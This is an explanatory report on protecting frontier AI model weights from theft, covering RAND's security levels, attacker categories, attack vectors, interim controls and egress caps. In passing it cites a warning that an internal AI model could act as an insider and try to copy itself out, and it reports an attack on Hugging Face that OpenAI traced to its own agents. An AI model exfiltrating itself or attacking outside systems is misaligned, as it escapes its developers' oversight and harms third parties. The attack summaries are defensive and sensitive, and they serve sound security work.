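# Interim and Comprehensive Security for Frontier AI Model Weights

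## Model weights, the attackers who want them and the five security levels

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training produces. To answer a question, a computer turns the text into numbers and combines them with the weights in an order set by the model's design. The weights hold the results of the developer's spending on chips, data and research, and they are stored in a file, so anyone who copies the file has the model.

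Securing the weights of frontier models (the models that match or beat the most capable of their day) means preventing exfiltration, the copying of data out of a system without permission. Developers can put some protections in place within weeks, but others take years because they need new buildings, specialised hardware and vetted staff. For most of that time, developers rely on measures known to be incomplete. How well those measures work depends on who wants the weights and what resources they have. Most of the vocabulary for discussing this comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, which RAND (2024), an American non-profit research organisation, published in May 2024.

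### What a thief gets

Frontier models are expensive to train but cheap to run. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and puts the cost of running a trained model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). At that price, GPT-4's training budget would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. In 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, an interview with RAND's lead author, Nevo estimated that stealing a model saves the thief at least hundreds of millions of dollars, and more if talent and infrastructure are included.

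Besides the file, the thief needs computing power and the model's architecture, the design that determines how the weights fit together. RAND treats the architecture as a weak barrier, because the structure of the weights may reveal it. Computing power is probably a bigger barrier than the price of half a cent suggests. That price assumes many suitable machines are already running, and a file of several terabytes will not load on a desktop computer. Unlike a state, an amateur who stole a frontier model might have to hand it to someone else to use it.

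A thief who steals a model's weights escapes most of the developer's safeguards. The developer screens requests, keeps logs that reveal misuse and closes accounts on its own servers, so these protections don't cover a stolen copy. Refusals trained into the model remain in the weights, but the thief can remove them by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on new examples. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts weight theft with the theft of know-how. A stolen training method helps only someone who has the chips, data and engineers to use it, whereas stolen weights work without further research.

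The developer also cannot undo the theft. A company can change stolen passwords, but it cannot change a stolen copy of a model. Because the original file is still in place, the company may not notice the theft for some time. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024. Once a model is public, guarding the remaining copies serves no purpose. The interim period matters because a control that arrives even a week after the theft protects only the next model.

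The size of frontier model weights helps defenders. The weights run to terabytes, and RAND expects them to grow, so copying them in bulk is easier to spot or block than stealing an architecture, which an engineer can memorise.

However, the weights exist in many copies, and RAND lists five environments in which a model needs protection. During training, the machines keep updating the weights and saving versions. Researchers then work on the finished model, for instance by fine-tuning it. Staff use it through an internal service, and the public uses it through an API, a programming interface open to the internet. Some customers run it on their own premises, on machines the developer does not control. The public service is the hardest constraint on security because customers expect it to be online all day, so the developer cannot simply disconnect it. Forgotten copies are also a danger. RAND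 points out that a thief can take the weights from an otherwise well-defended company if a less secure copy exists somewhere, and its benchmark for even a modest level of security includes keeping weights on servers and off laptops.

### Five attackers, five levels

RAND sorts attackers into five operational capacity categories, OC1 to OC5, and defines each by the people, time and money behind a single operation. The category titles are only illustrations, and the definitions take precedence over them. Each category also includes everything the weaker ones can do. A matching scale of security levels, SL1 to SL5, rates a system by the strongest category of attacker it can likely withstand.

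| Attacker | People and time | Budget | Starting position | Level that answers it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One person with limited professional skill, several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access | SL1 |
| OC2, professional opportunists | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack tools, no access | SL2 |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; insiders have less skill and money but legitimate access | SL3 |
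| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, intercepted communications | SL4 |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the strongest states | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | SL5 |

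Each budget covers one operation and leaves out what the attacker already owns. A state with a stock of unpublished software flaws, for example, pays very little to reuse one. RAND therefore warns against the common habit of judging a system's security by what it would cost to build an attack from scratch. The top cyber-capable nations can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

OC3 includes attackers as different as a criminal gang with a million dollars and a disgruntled senior researcher with a valid login but no hacking skill. RAND groups them because defending against either costs about the same, though it concedes that the measures only partly overlap. As a result, SL2 leaves out the insider threat, meaning theft or sabotage by someone with legitimate access, although RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

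Every level includes all the controls of the levels below it. SL1 amounts to sensible use of commercial products. SL2 applies industry good practice everywhere and closes gaps in coverage. SL3 focuses on insiders. Dedicated machines hold the weights, staff use the model through software that makes copying the file hard, and sensitive actions need two-person authorisation, which the system enforces so that no one can carry them out alone. At SL4, RAND no longer relies on software or general-purpose hardware at the critical points. It calls for a hardware-enforced limit on how much data can leave in a given time (an egress cap), and for confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted except inside the processor that uses it. SL5 moves the weights, except those in production use, onto a network with no outside connection. SL3 requires two independent security layers, SL4 requires four and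 SL5 requires eight.

SL5 is defined more cautiously than the lower levels. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" the attacker specified for its level, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority operations. In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 could not be achieved with existing means.

### Thirty-eight ways to the file

Under the scale lies a catalogue of 38 attack vectors in nine categories. Four categories cover ordinary digital intrusion:

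- running unauthorised code
- stealing credentials
- breaking the access-control system
- going around that system

A fifth category covers attacks specific to AI, such as exploiting flaws in machine-learning software or reconstructing a model from its answers. The other four go well beyond hacking. They are eavesdropping and other unusual routes to data, physical intrusion, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and planting a spy as a job candidate. The vectors range from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building. RAND included a vector if its researchers found a real-world use of it, if most experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for uses that never became public.

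To estimate how feasible each attack vector is, the team interviewed 32 experts from national security agencies, the security industry, AI companies and the study of insider threats. The experts gave first estimates, the researchers sent them a tentative table to correct, and the experts debated it in person at workshops. The resulting scores run from 1 to 5, where 1 means up to a 20% chance of success, 2 means 20 to 40%, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80%. RAND calls the scores a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion and says they are not mathematical averages. Most experts commented on only a minority of vectors, and the researchers discarded opinions that known cases contradicted.

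| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding existing flaws in the machine-learning software | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social engineering (tricking staff) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Additional, less secure copies | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Digital access to air-gapped networks | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Side channels (e.g. leaked emanations) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

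In the top row, an amateur has less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in the software that the model runs on, and a top state has more than an 80% chance. RAND used these two figures in its press release. The figures in between are more useful to a defender. The chance is 20 to 40% for a lone professional and 60 to 80% for both a crime syndicate and an ordinary state operation, so a company that worries only about foreign intelligence services misses most of the threat from this vector.

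Each percentage is the chance that an attack directly helps the attacker towards the weights, even if several more steps remain before the theft. The scores assume an average technology company at SL1, so a better-defended developer should be harder to attack successfully than the table suggests. But each score covers a single operation. If ten unconnected amateurs each had a 20% chance, the ceiling of the lowest band, the chance that at least one of them succeeded would be close to 90%. RAND also suspects that it generally understates the threat, because many state operations never become public and defenders don't know about some techniques.

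The figure for amateurs is probably the most outdated, because it assumes that they lack skill, and AI tools can supply some. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes growing evidence that malicious actors and state-linked groups use such tools in real cyberattacks. RAND noted that the nature of this vector could change very quickly.

The benchmark introduces defences against an attack vector at the lowest security level whose attacker scores above 1 on that vector. Flaws in machine-learning software score 2 at OC2, so defences against them begin at SL2. Side channels first score above 1 at OC4. RAND says that eight vectors are likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 and feasible for states, though applying the rule to the published table gives nine. A vector that scores 1 can still succeed almost one time in five, and the rule alone does not require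 the benchmark to cover it.

### What a level is worth

A security level is a benchmark based on expert judgement and carries no certificate. RAND describes the levels as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and intends them to inform a security team's decisions, not replace them. A developer might implement every listed measure badly and lose its weights, or reach the same protection by other means. The benchmark is good at revealing a consistent shortfall. Extra strength in one area also does not make up for a gap in another, because an attacker facing excellent software defences can bribe an engineer instead.

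The experts RAND consulted largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and had minor disagreements about the details of SL3, but their views on the higher levels varied widely. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Given this disagreement, SL4 is best read as a considered guess about what that level of security requires.

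A claim that a company "is at SL3" should also specify which asset it covers and, given the five environments above, which copies. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues now separate weight security levels from insight security levels, which concern research know-how, and accept that a developer might reasonably aim for level 4 on its weights and level 2 on its ideas.

### Interim measures and comprehensive hardening

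An interim measure is a control that a developer can put in place quickly and that is meant to serve until a stronger one is ready, so a quick control with no planned replacement does not count as interim.

Comprehensive hardening is a full set of network, hardware, physical, personnel and supply-chain controls designed to work together against a specified attacker. One can judge whether the set is complete only if the attacker is specified. Some of the controls are long-lead, meaning that a developer must plan them years ahead because they depend on construction, chip design or vetting.

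Interim measures are either first steps, which become part of the hardened system, or stopgaps, which are removed when the stronger control arrives. The difference affects how much to spend, since money put into a first step isn't wasted. A stopgap needs a written removal date or condition, or it lingers and people learn to work around it.

Cutting the list of people with access is quick, because an administrator can revoke permissions in a day once managers have agreed whose to revoke. It is also a first step toward SL3 and the levels above it, which restrict access in the same way. Some of RAND's experts insisted that nobody can secure weights unless the list shrinks to perhaps the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND proposes better interfaces, which let staff work with the model without being able to read out the weight file. A developer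 might therefore cut access to 20 people in an emergency and go back up to 60 when the interface is ready. Restricting access to 60 would then be a first step, and the further cut to 20 a stopgap. A plan that lists only "reduce access" doesn't distinguish the two, and researchers who lost access will want to know whether they will get it back.

A developer can temporarily halt some work, for example by suspending deliveries to customers' own premises until it has hardware it trusts there. This is purely a stopgap. It removes an occasion for attack but doesn't block any attacker, and how much it helps depends on the environment. Suspending deliveries prevents new copies of the weights from being made, while suspending a training run does much less to protect existing weights, which an insider can still reach. To count as a stopgap, the halt must also name the control it is waiting for. Otherwise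 it is either a permanent change of policy or a pause that will end when commercial pressure gets strong enough. Comprehensive hardening includes a related measure. At SL5, RAND ranks security above availability, to the point of forbidding staff to connect an outside device to the isolated network even to repair a critical fault.

An **air gap** means that a network has no connection to the outside. For old models that nobody is using, it may well be a fast first step, since pulling out a cable takes a minute. Isolating working systems is harder. RAND places completely isolated networks for training and research among the advanced measures that developers should start on early because they may take years. Staff need ways to bring in code and data and to take out results, and each of these paths has to be safe. Serving customers from an isolated network is harder still. RAND's *Highly Secure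 Inference Data Centers* describes purpose-built SL5 facilities for running trained models, which are only partly isolated and use data diodes (links that carry traffic in one direction only), limited connectivity and fixed software.

An air gap alone is not comprehensive hardening. RAND gave an OC5 attacker a 60 to 80% chance of gaining digital access to an air-gapped network, even though its scoring assumed that the air gap was in place. Attackers can also use bribery or compromised equipment. "Air gap" can therefore describe a first step, a long-lead control or one component of a hardened system, so the label should apply to a particular installation and its scope.

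### Quick, or years

Planners also need to divide the measures by how long they take. RAND judged most of its urgent priorities feasible within about a year if the organisation gives the work priority, and estimated that the measures against the most capable attackers might take, for example, five years. The security team cannot make any of the quick improvements alone. Cutting access takes research time, and hardening an interface takes engineers away from products, so without coordinated effort a one-month measure can easily take two years.

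Extra effort speeds up the slow group less. For the strictest level of security for research know-how, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list specialised construction, accreditation, possible coordination with government and a supply of cleared staff, and say that the facilities alone can take years to complete. A company can pay to shorten some of this work, but it has to start building and vetting staff before it needs the protection.

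The longer a security control takes to put in place, the riskier it is to wait for evidence that it is needed. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in AI policy: acting too early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. A developer can wait and still react in time if a control takes three weeks, but it must commit to a five-year control long before anyone can show that a model warrants the protection. For this reason, RAND makes an exception to its usual advice to complete one level before investing in the next. For developers that must climb several levels within a few years, it recommends starting immediately on the measures that cannot be hurried, even while the lower levels are unfinished.

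## Controls that can be in place within weeks or months

In its 2024 study, RAND named seven measures that frontier developers should take first:

- keep all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems with access controls
- reduce the number of people with authorised access
- harden the interfaces through which staff work with the weights
- hire outside red teams, meaning testers who attack a system with its owner's permission
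- build redundant layers of defence
- run insider-threat programmes
- adopt confidential computing

RAND said at the time that none of the seven measures was in wide use and that developers could achieve all of them within a year. Six depend mostly on the developer's own decisions. The seventh, confidential computing, also depends on what chipmakers sell, and RAND's experts did not consider it ready for production in mid-2024.

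A security team starting from nothing would first count the copies of the weights and move them to a few systems. Next it would reduce access, require a second person for sensitive actions and close outbound connections. It would then harden interfaces, set up an insider-threat programme and bring in outside red teams. The order matters most at the start, because later controls protect only the copies and accounts that the team has found. A well-staffed company could run the last few steps in parallel.

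### Finding every copy and moving it

To count the copies of the weights, the team first searches servers, cloud accounts, backups and laptops for files large enough to be weights, then checks transfer logs for copies that have since moved. It also has to look for compressed copies. RAND points out that a model can still perform decently when each weight takes up only 4 bits. A 4-bit copy is a quarter of the size of a 16-bit original and has a different digital fingerprint, so a search for exact duplicates would miss it.

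The team must also decide which models to count, because companies have more than their public products. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary on the models that AI companies use internally, describes several other kinds. "Helpful-only" versions have no trained refusals, and staff use them in safety tests. Researchers train "model organisms" to misbehave in order to study the misbehaviour. Companies also build models for internal jobs such as monitoring, and more permissive versions for specialists in fields like cybersecurity. A helpful-only copy would be more useful to a thief than the public model, because the thief would not have to remove the refusals. Yet RAND's table of weight controls lists a central inventory of production models only, which would leave out most of these.

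Once the team has a list of the copies, it deletes those nobody needs and moves the rest. At SL2, RAND allows stray copies inside the company network if the same rules cover them and the company either blocks copies that break the rules or regularly searches for them. At SL3, the weights sit in a few centrally managed places, perhaps one each for training, research and production, and researchers cannot make another copy. The machines that hold the weights do not run less secure software or serve other organisations. Setting up a new data centre still requires a full copy, so several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, must approve each copy.

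Centralising the weights prevents theft from forgotten, less secure copies. RAND also describes this as a prerequisite for many other controls, since nobody can monitor a file whose location they don't know.

Consolidating model weights onto fewer systems is less convenient for researchers, who can no longer copy a model to a spare server and may have to wait for the shared system. Any count of the copies also goes out of date quickly, because training runs keep saving new versions and backups add more. A one-off search therefore achieves little unless the company also stops people making new copies. Consolidation also means that a single break-in at a central store can give an attacker every model the company has, so it improves security only if the remaining systems are much better defended than the ones the company emptied.

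### Cutting the number of people and services with access

RAND's SL2 benchmark lets the whole relevant development team access the weights, while SL3 limits the number of people by type of access. Up to 100 people may run code of their choice against the weights through a channel that limits the output. Up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and only 20 may copy them. Permissions expire unless someone renews them, so an engineer who changes teams eventually loses access even if nobody removes her.

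Limiting who can access the weights mainly protects against stolen credentials. RAND describes how attackers broke into LastPass, which makes password-management software. They exploited a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer, more than two years after the program's maker had fixed it, then recorded the employee's keystrokes and used the password to reach sensitive material. Companies can't prevent every such break-in, but a password stolen from an employee without access to the weights doesn't put the weights at direct risk.

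The list has to include contractors and software as well as employees. In another of RAND's cases, thieves entered the retailer Target's network through its heating and ventilation supplier. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026, in which a contractor's access let an unauthorised group reach the company's Mythos Preview model on the day of its limited release. Access to a model is a lesser loss than a copied weight file, but a contractor's login with access to the weights could expose them in the same way. RAND bars outside services from the weights at SL3. The list should also include AI agents, because the commentary warns that an internal model could become an insider threat and try to copy itself out.

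Shortening the access list makes work harder for researchers who need to look inside models, and they will ask for exceptions. Each exception may be reasonable, but a list of 50 people can easily grow back to 200 in a year if nobody has to justify renewals. The cut also fails if many administrators can add names, because an attacker who takes over one of their accounts can give himself access.

### Requiring a second person

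Two-person authorisation protects against malicious employees and compromised accounts. RAND applies the rule at SL3 to changes in sensitive code, because someone who can change the code that protects the weights could get them without authorisation. Security staff must also review sensitive actions before they take effect, which RAND accepts may cause significant delay.

RAND considers it critical that nobody can bypass the rule, and it names three ways people do. A tool may have a "force submit" function, someone may edit the files directly instead of using the tool, or the tool may have a flaw. The "force submit" function is the hardest to give up because engineers sometimes need to repair a failing service at night, when no approver is awake. Most companies will want an emergency override, and a sensible one alerts the security team at once and expires within hours.

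An approver who sees dozens of requests a day will stop reading them, so the approval rule should cover only a few kinds of action. At SL4, RAND adds a waiting period of at least 24 hours between proposing and accepting a change to the software that controls access to the weights. Otherwise, an attacker who controls several employees' devices could propose a change and approve it overnight. Software alone can enforce the delay, so a developer can adopt it before meeting the rest of SL4.

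### An illustrative calculation

To illustrate how the two controls work together, suppose each account with access to the weights has a 0.5% chance of being compromised in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* accounts is compromised that year is then 1 − 0.995ⁿ, which is 99% for 1,000 accounts and 22% for 50.

If every sensitive action needs two people, an attacker must compromise two accounts. Suppose each account independently has a 0.5% chance of being compromised. With 50 accounts, there is a 77.8% chance that none is compromised and a 19.6% chance that exactly one is (50 × 0.005 × 0.995⁴⁹), which leaves a 2.6% chance of two or more. With 1,000 accounts, the chance of two or more is 96%, so two-person authorisation adds very little protection if a company adopts it before cutting the number of accounts with access.

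Faster detection also reduces the risk. The 2.6% figure includes any two compromises in the same year, even if the company recovers the first account before the second is compromised. If it recovers every hijacked account within a month, the chance that an attacker ever holds two at once drops to about 0.5%.

The 2.6% relies heavily on its assumptions. Each of the last four rows below changes one of them and leaves the others alone.

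| Situation | Yearly chance that an attacker gets through |
|---|---|
| 1,000 accounts, one is enough | 99% |
| 1,000 accounts, two needed | 96% |
| 50 accounts, one is enough | 22% |
| 50 accounts, two needed | 2.6% |
| The same, with a 5% chance that one event exposes several accounts | 7.5% |
| The same, but colleagues approve half of all malicious requests | 12% |
| The same, with a 20% chance that the attacker takes over the approval system | 22% |
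| The same, but a determined attacker raises the risk to 5% per account | 72% |

Attackers often compromise several accounts at once because the accounts share a login system, a brand of laptop or an administrator. An attacker may also use one account to get into another. In the 2022 Uber breach, according to RAND, the attacker obtained one set of credentials by deception, used them to get into the company's security software and from there ran code on other machines.

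An attacker who takes over the approval system can approve their own requests. If the chance of that is 20%, the total risk returns to 22%, the same as without a second approver. Administrators also add risk. If five of them could each switch the rule off, and their accounts carried the same 0.5% risk as everyone else's, the total risk would rise from 2.6% to about 5%. The approval system therefore needs at least as much protection as the weights.

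The last row is the most worrying for a developer that expects attention from a state. An attacker who wants one company's weights will target specific people instead of waiting for a random password to leak, and can choose them from a list of 50 people with access. Developers therefore need to make each remaining account harder to steal as well as cut access. RAND's SL2 benchmark requires physical security keys for this reason, since criminals can rent a service for $400 a month that defeats some weaker forms of two-step login.

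### Blocking outbound connections

On a "deny-by-default" network, a machine holding weights can reach only approved destinations, whereas an ordinary computer can usually connect to any address on the internet. This hampers intruders because malicious software usually needs to contact its operator for instructions, and a thief eventually has to send the weights somewhere.

The effectiveness of a block on outbound network traffic depends on its list of exceptions. If the list includes a popular cloud storage service, a thief can open an account there and upload the weights to an approved address. A cap on outbound data would at least slow the upload. The block does not stop someone from carrying data out of the building on a disk, or limit what the public can learn by questioning the model.

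This is probably the most disruptive of the early controls for researchers, because they constantly download software, fetch data and use online tools. The team needs to provide internal copies of common software before it closes the connection, or it will have to grant many exceptions in the first week. OpenAI tightened its research environments in a hurry after a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, that it traced to its own agents. It paused runs of frontier models on research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way to execute code fairly quickly, then reviewed the workloads one by one. OpenAI says that meeting its new security standards has caused "great cost and delays" to frontier research. It was responding to a danger from models, but the same restriction would also have hindered a human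 thief.

### What OpenAI tightened in 2025

Press reports from July 2025, drawing on the Financial Times, give the best public picture of a frontier developer introducing several quick controls at once. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, OpenAI kept internal systems offline unless they had explicit approval for internet access, to protect the weights. It also introduced biometric checks, tightened entry to its data centres and hired security specialists with military backgrounds. SiliconANGLE (2025) adds that OpenAI had cut off parts of its infrastructure from outside networks altogether.

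OpenAI also adopted "information tenting", which limits knowledge of a project to people cleared for it. While it was developing o1, codenamed Strawberry, staff could discuss the project only with colleagues who were also cleared for it. Tenting is most useful for protecting ideas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call compartmentalisation the central organising principle for protecting research know-how, which employees can take with them in their heads. Tenting helps protect weights only if it also limits who can open the project's files.

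SiliconANGLE presents the measures as a way to prevent a repeat of the DeepSeek affair, in which OpenAI accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of using the outputs of OpenAI's models to train its own. Fingerprint readers and offline servers would do little to prevent this, because a company can collect a model's outputs as an ordinary customer. Defending against it requires monitoring the public service for suspicious patterns of use. The controls are much better suited to preventing theft of the weights. The press accounts don't include the figures an outsider would need to judge the controls, such as how many people kept access and how many exceptions OpenAI granted.

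### Hardening the interfaces that read the weights

Hardening protects the weights from a dishonest researcher and from anyone who takes over a researcher's computer. RAND suggests three designs for the copy-resistant software that SL3 requires.

In the first, staff use only functions that the security team has certified. For ordinary questions to the model, the function accepts text and returns text. For fine-tuning, trusted researchers get two functions. One runs inputs through the model and returns the results of its final layer. The other takes the corrections calculated for that layer during training and passes them back through the model. Neither function returns the weights.

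Certifying functions takes skill, because ones that look harmless can leak the weights. RAND gives the example of code that returns the weight at a given position in the file. A thief can run it for every position to get all the weights. An engineer could also extract the weights through a function that scores the model on any measure the engineer chooses.

The second design lets researchers run any code they like on a machine that releases very little data. RAND suggests limiting its output each year to less than 1% of the size of the weights.

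The third is a sealed room where engineers can handle the weights freely on computers with no outside network and no working USB or Bluetooth connections. Guards make sure that no electronic devices go in or out, so information can leave only on paper or in someone's memory. RAND finds this promising for the most flexible work, though expensive and hard to expand.

Hardening probably disrupts researchers more than any other measure in this group. RAND acknowledges that many existing ways of working, including popular software for debugging and interpretability research (the study of what happens inside a model), fit none of the three designs because they need full access to the weights. A company that imposes the rule overnight will stop some of its own safety research. A better plan is to start with the public service, which only needs to receive and return text, and move research teams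 over as their tools are ready. Small sealed rooms can serve the people whose tools will take longest. The work takes months, and until it is finished the company still depends on short access lists and second approvals.

A hardened interface can still be vulnerable through the software it relies on. Machine-learning programs use large amounts of outside code, and a flaw anywhere in it could give an attacker control of the machine. RAND therefore recommends that any code that touches the weights be simple and use as little outside code as possible.

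### Starting an insider-threat programme

Technical controls limit what a dishonest employee can do, while an insider-threat programme tries to identify dishonest employees. In RAND's version for SL3, the company checks the background of everyone it hires and extensively screens people with access to the weights every six months. Staff learn how to recognise an approach from a foreign agent and where to report odd behaviour. They also know that the company monitors what they do with the weights and will prosecute theft, which may deter some of them.

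The reporting channel is the cheapest part, and a company can open one in a few weeks. RAND cites a US Department of Defense report on employees convicted of taking data. In almost 40% of the cases, colleagues had noticed worrying behaviour or changes before the arrest. Some of those thefts might have ended earlier if the colleagues had spoken up. But in most cases it seems nobody noticed anything, so a company can't count on its staff to spot a careful spy.

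The programme can at least partly address bribery, blackmail and planted job candidates. Background checks do little against someone with a clean record whom an intelligence service later recruits, or whose family it threatens, which is one reason to repeat the screening. For people who handle the weights, the controls on copying and approval remain the more dependable protection.

Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that OpenAI and Anthropic have been recruiting from the American intelligence services. Former intelligence officers should know how a foreign service recruits an engineer, though hiring them is only the start of a security programme.

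Monitoring staff has drawbacks that are harder to measure than lost computing time. Researchers used to an open, university-like culture may resent it, and some may leave. Colleagues may also report someone for being foreign or awkward, which is unfair to the person and wastes investigators' time. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends that companies survey staff before tightening controls and offer counselling and flexible working to people in the most pressured roles. These measures are also meant to improve security, since staff who trust the programme are more likely to report concerns to it.

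### Commissioning outside red teams

A red team finds weaknesses, such as a forgotten server or an approval tool with a bypass, that the developer must then fix. At SL2, RAND requires an accredited outside company to test the system. By SL3, it calls for a well-funded elite team with access to the design and the code, any further information the testers request, and working employee logins so they can find out what an insider could do. The team pays special attention to the login system and the interfaces to the weights.

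RAND links this work to its SL3 requirement for two independent security layers, each of which should hold even if the other fails completely. Testers attack each layer separately, and the whole system fails if either layer does. This shows the developer whether the layers are redundant. Two-person authorisation and a hardened interface, for example, amount to a single layer if one administrator account controls both.

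A useful security test takes up researchers' time, because someone has to explain the systems and then repair them. It also gives outsiders temporary access to the company's most sensitive designs, so their logins need expiry dates like everyone else's. The most common way to waste money on a test is to define its scope too narrowly. If the contract excludes the research clusters because a deadline is near, the testers will report on parts of the company that a thief would ignore. Results also go out of date, and a test done before a major change to the network is of little use afterwards.

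### From the short list to a full SL3 programme

A developer that has taken all these steps has made a good start on SL3 but still has a lot to do. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published in August 2026, sets out 262 controls against organised cybercrime and insider threats. RAND adapted them from Special Publication 800-53, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) catalogue of security controls for federal agencies, to counter 31 attack vectors that its researchers consider highly feasible. Linking the controls to specific attacks helps a developer explain why each one is there, and security teams and auditors who have worked with federal systems will recognise most of the vocabulary.

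RAND designed the programme to be implemented over six to 12 months, so a developer can add controls in stages. The pace is still demanding, because finishing all 262 controls means completing about five a week over a year, or about ten a week over six months. Some will take an afternoon, and others, like the hardened interfaces, will take most of the period. A sensible team would start the slow ones in the first month. It would also begin by counting the copies of the weights and reducing access to them, because so many of the other controls depend on those two steps.

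The 2026 framework is much closer to a work plan for developers than the 2024 benchmark was. The benchmark described SL3 measure by measure and referred readers to another NIST publication, written for contractors that handle sensitive government information.

Developers have made progress since the 2024 list. *Closing the AI Security Gap* rates the leading companies as broadly equivalent to SL3 and some of their measures as closer to SL4. Its main example is Anthropic, whose February 2026 risk report describes allowing only approved programs to run and controlling outbound traffic. The most recent press assessments are slightly less favourable. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) says the Financial Times reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or slightly below level three. The rating comes from two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to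 Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*.

Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, said that neither was fully at SL3, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). She called for improvements including tighter limits on employees' access to sensitive information, similar to the access cut that RAND wanted in 2024. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and the more advanced state-backed hackers, and said that no leading developer had reached the level required.

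If these accounts are right, two of the richest companies in the field had not completed SL3 two and a half years after RAND said its first priorities could be achieved within a year. SL3 covers much more than those seven measures, so the comparison is a little unfair, but it suggests that technical difficulty was not the main obstacle. The experts the Financial Times interviewed pointed to the way security measures slow research, which every developer has reason to avoid while its competitors keep moving. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, concluded that the companies could do much more and that the government should require them to.

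## Capping outbound traffic and the time it buys

An egress cap limits how much data can leave a network, while blocking outbound connections limits where the data can go. The cap helps because model weights are so large that a thief cannot send them out in moments, as he could a company's emails or source code. Part of the file is also worth far less to him than the whole.

Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB, whatever method they used. Most early controls reduce the chance that an attacker gets in, whereas a cap keeps working after a break-in, as long as the attacker does not control the cap itself. Greenblatt (2024), in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, argued that a limit might protect the weights even on servers an attacker had totally compromised,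 and that it would be relatively simple to enforce.

### How long a copy takes

The time a thief needs to copy the weights over a network is:

time = file size in bits ÷ rate the attacker can use unnoticed

A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte (TB), or 8 trillion bits.

| Rate the attacker can use | 1 TB file | File ten times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 80 seconds |
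| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 2.2 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 9.3 days |

A theft that takes 13 minutes is probably over before anyone reads the alert. If it takes 22 hours, a team working through the night has a chance to stop it, and if it takes 93 days, even a monthly review would happen three times before it finished.

The last column matters because a thief can shrink the weights before sending them. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) estimates that attackers could make weights 16 to 100 times smaller with little loss of quality, which would turn months of copying into days. Its main tests used small models, so the figure for a frontier model is uncertain. A cautious planner would divide the copying time by at least 16, which cuts the 93 days to about six.

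The extra time helps only if the defender is monitoring for theft. Brown and colleagues use a simple model in which the defender has the same chance *p* of noticing the theft each day, so the thief succeeds with probability (1 − *p*) raised to the number of days. If *p* is 1%, a 93-day theft succeeds 39% of the time and a 9.3-day theft 91% of the time. If better monitoring raises *p* to 5%, these figures fall to under 1% and 62%. Keeping *p* fixed overstates the defender's chance of catching a slow theft, because a thief who sends less each day is probably also harder to spot.

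### Setting the cap

A developer should enforce the cap at the edge of the weight enclave, the isolated machines that alone have direct access to the weights. The cap should run on equipment that those machines cannot reconfigure, since an attacker who controls a server can switch off any limit running on it. A developer can set up a first version within weeks as a rule on a separate firewall. RAND calls for hardware enforcement at SL4, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for a physical bandwidth limit, which takes much longer to build.

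The cap should count everything that crosses the boundary, including logs, monitoring data and backups as well as the model's answers, because a thief will use any traffic that is exempt. The team also needs a limit on the monthly total, since a limit per second doesn't stop a thief who sends the file out slowly. And it has to add up the traffic from every site that holds the model. If ten clusters each have a cap of 1 megabit per second, a thief with access to all of them can take a tenth of the file from each and finish in about nine days. Developers can make room under the cap by doing more work inside the enclave. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* suggests, for example, removing the model's reasoning from its responses before they leave.

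At 1 megabit per second, moving a new 1 TB model from a research cluster to the serving cluster would take 93 days, so the developer will eventually need a temporary increase in the cap or a separate route for such transfers. Either one should require two people's approval, apply only to a named file and destination, and close when the transfer ends. Anyone who can lift the cap alone can remove the main obstacle to bulk theft, so that person should be counted among the few people with access to the weights.

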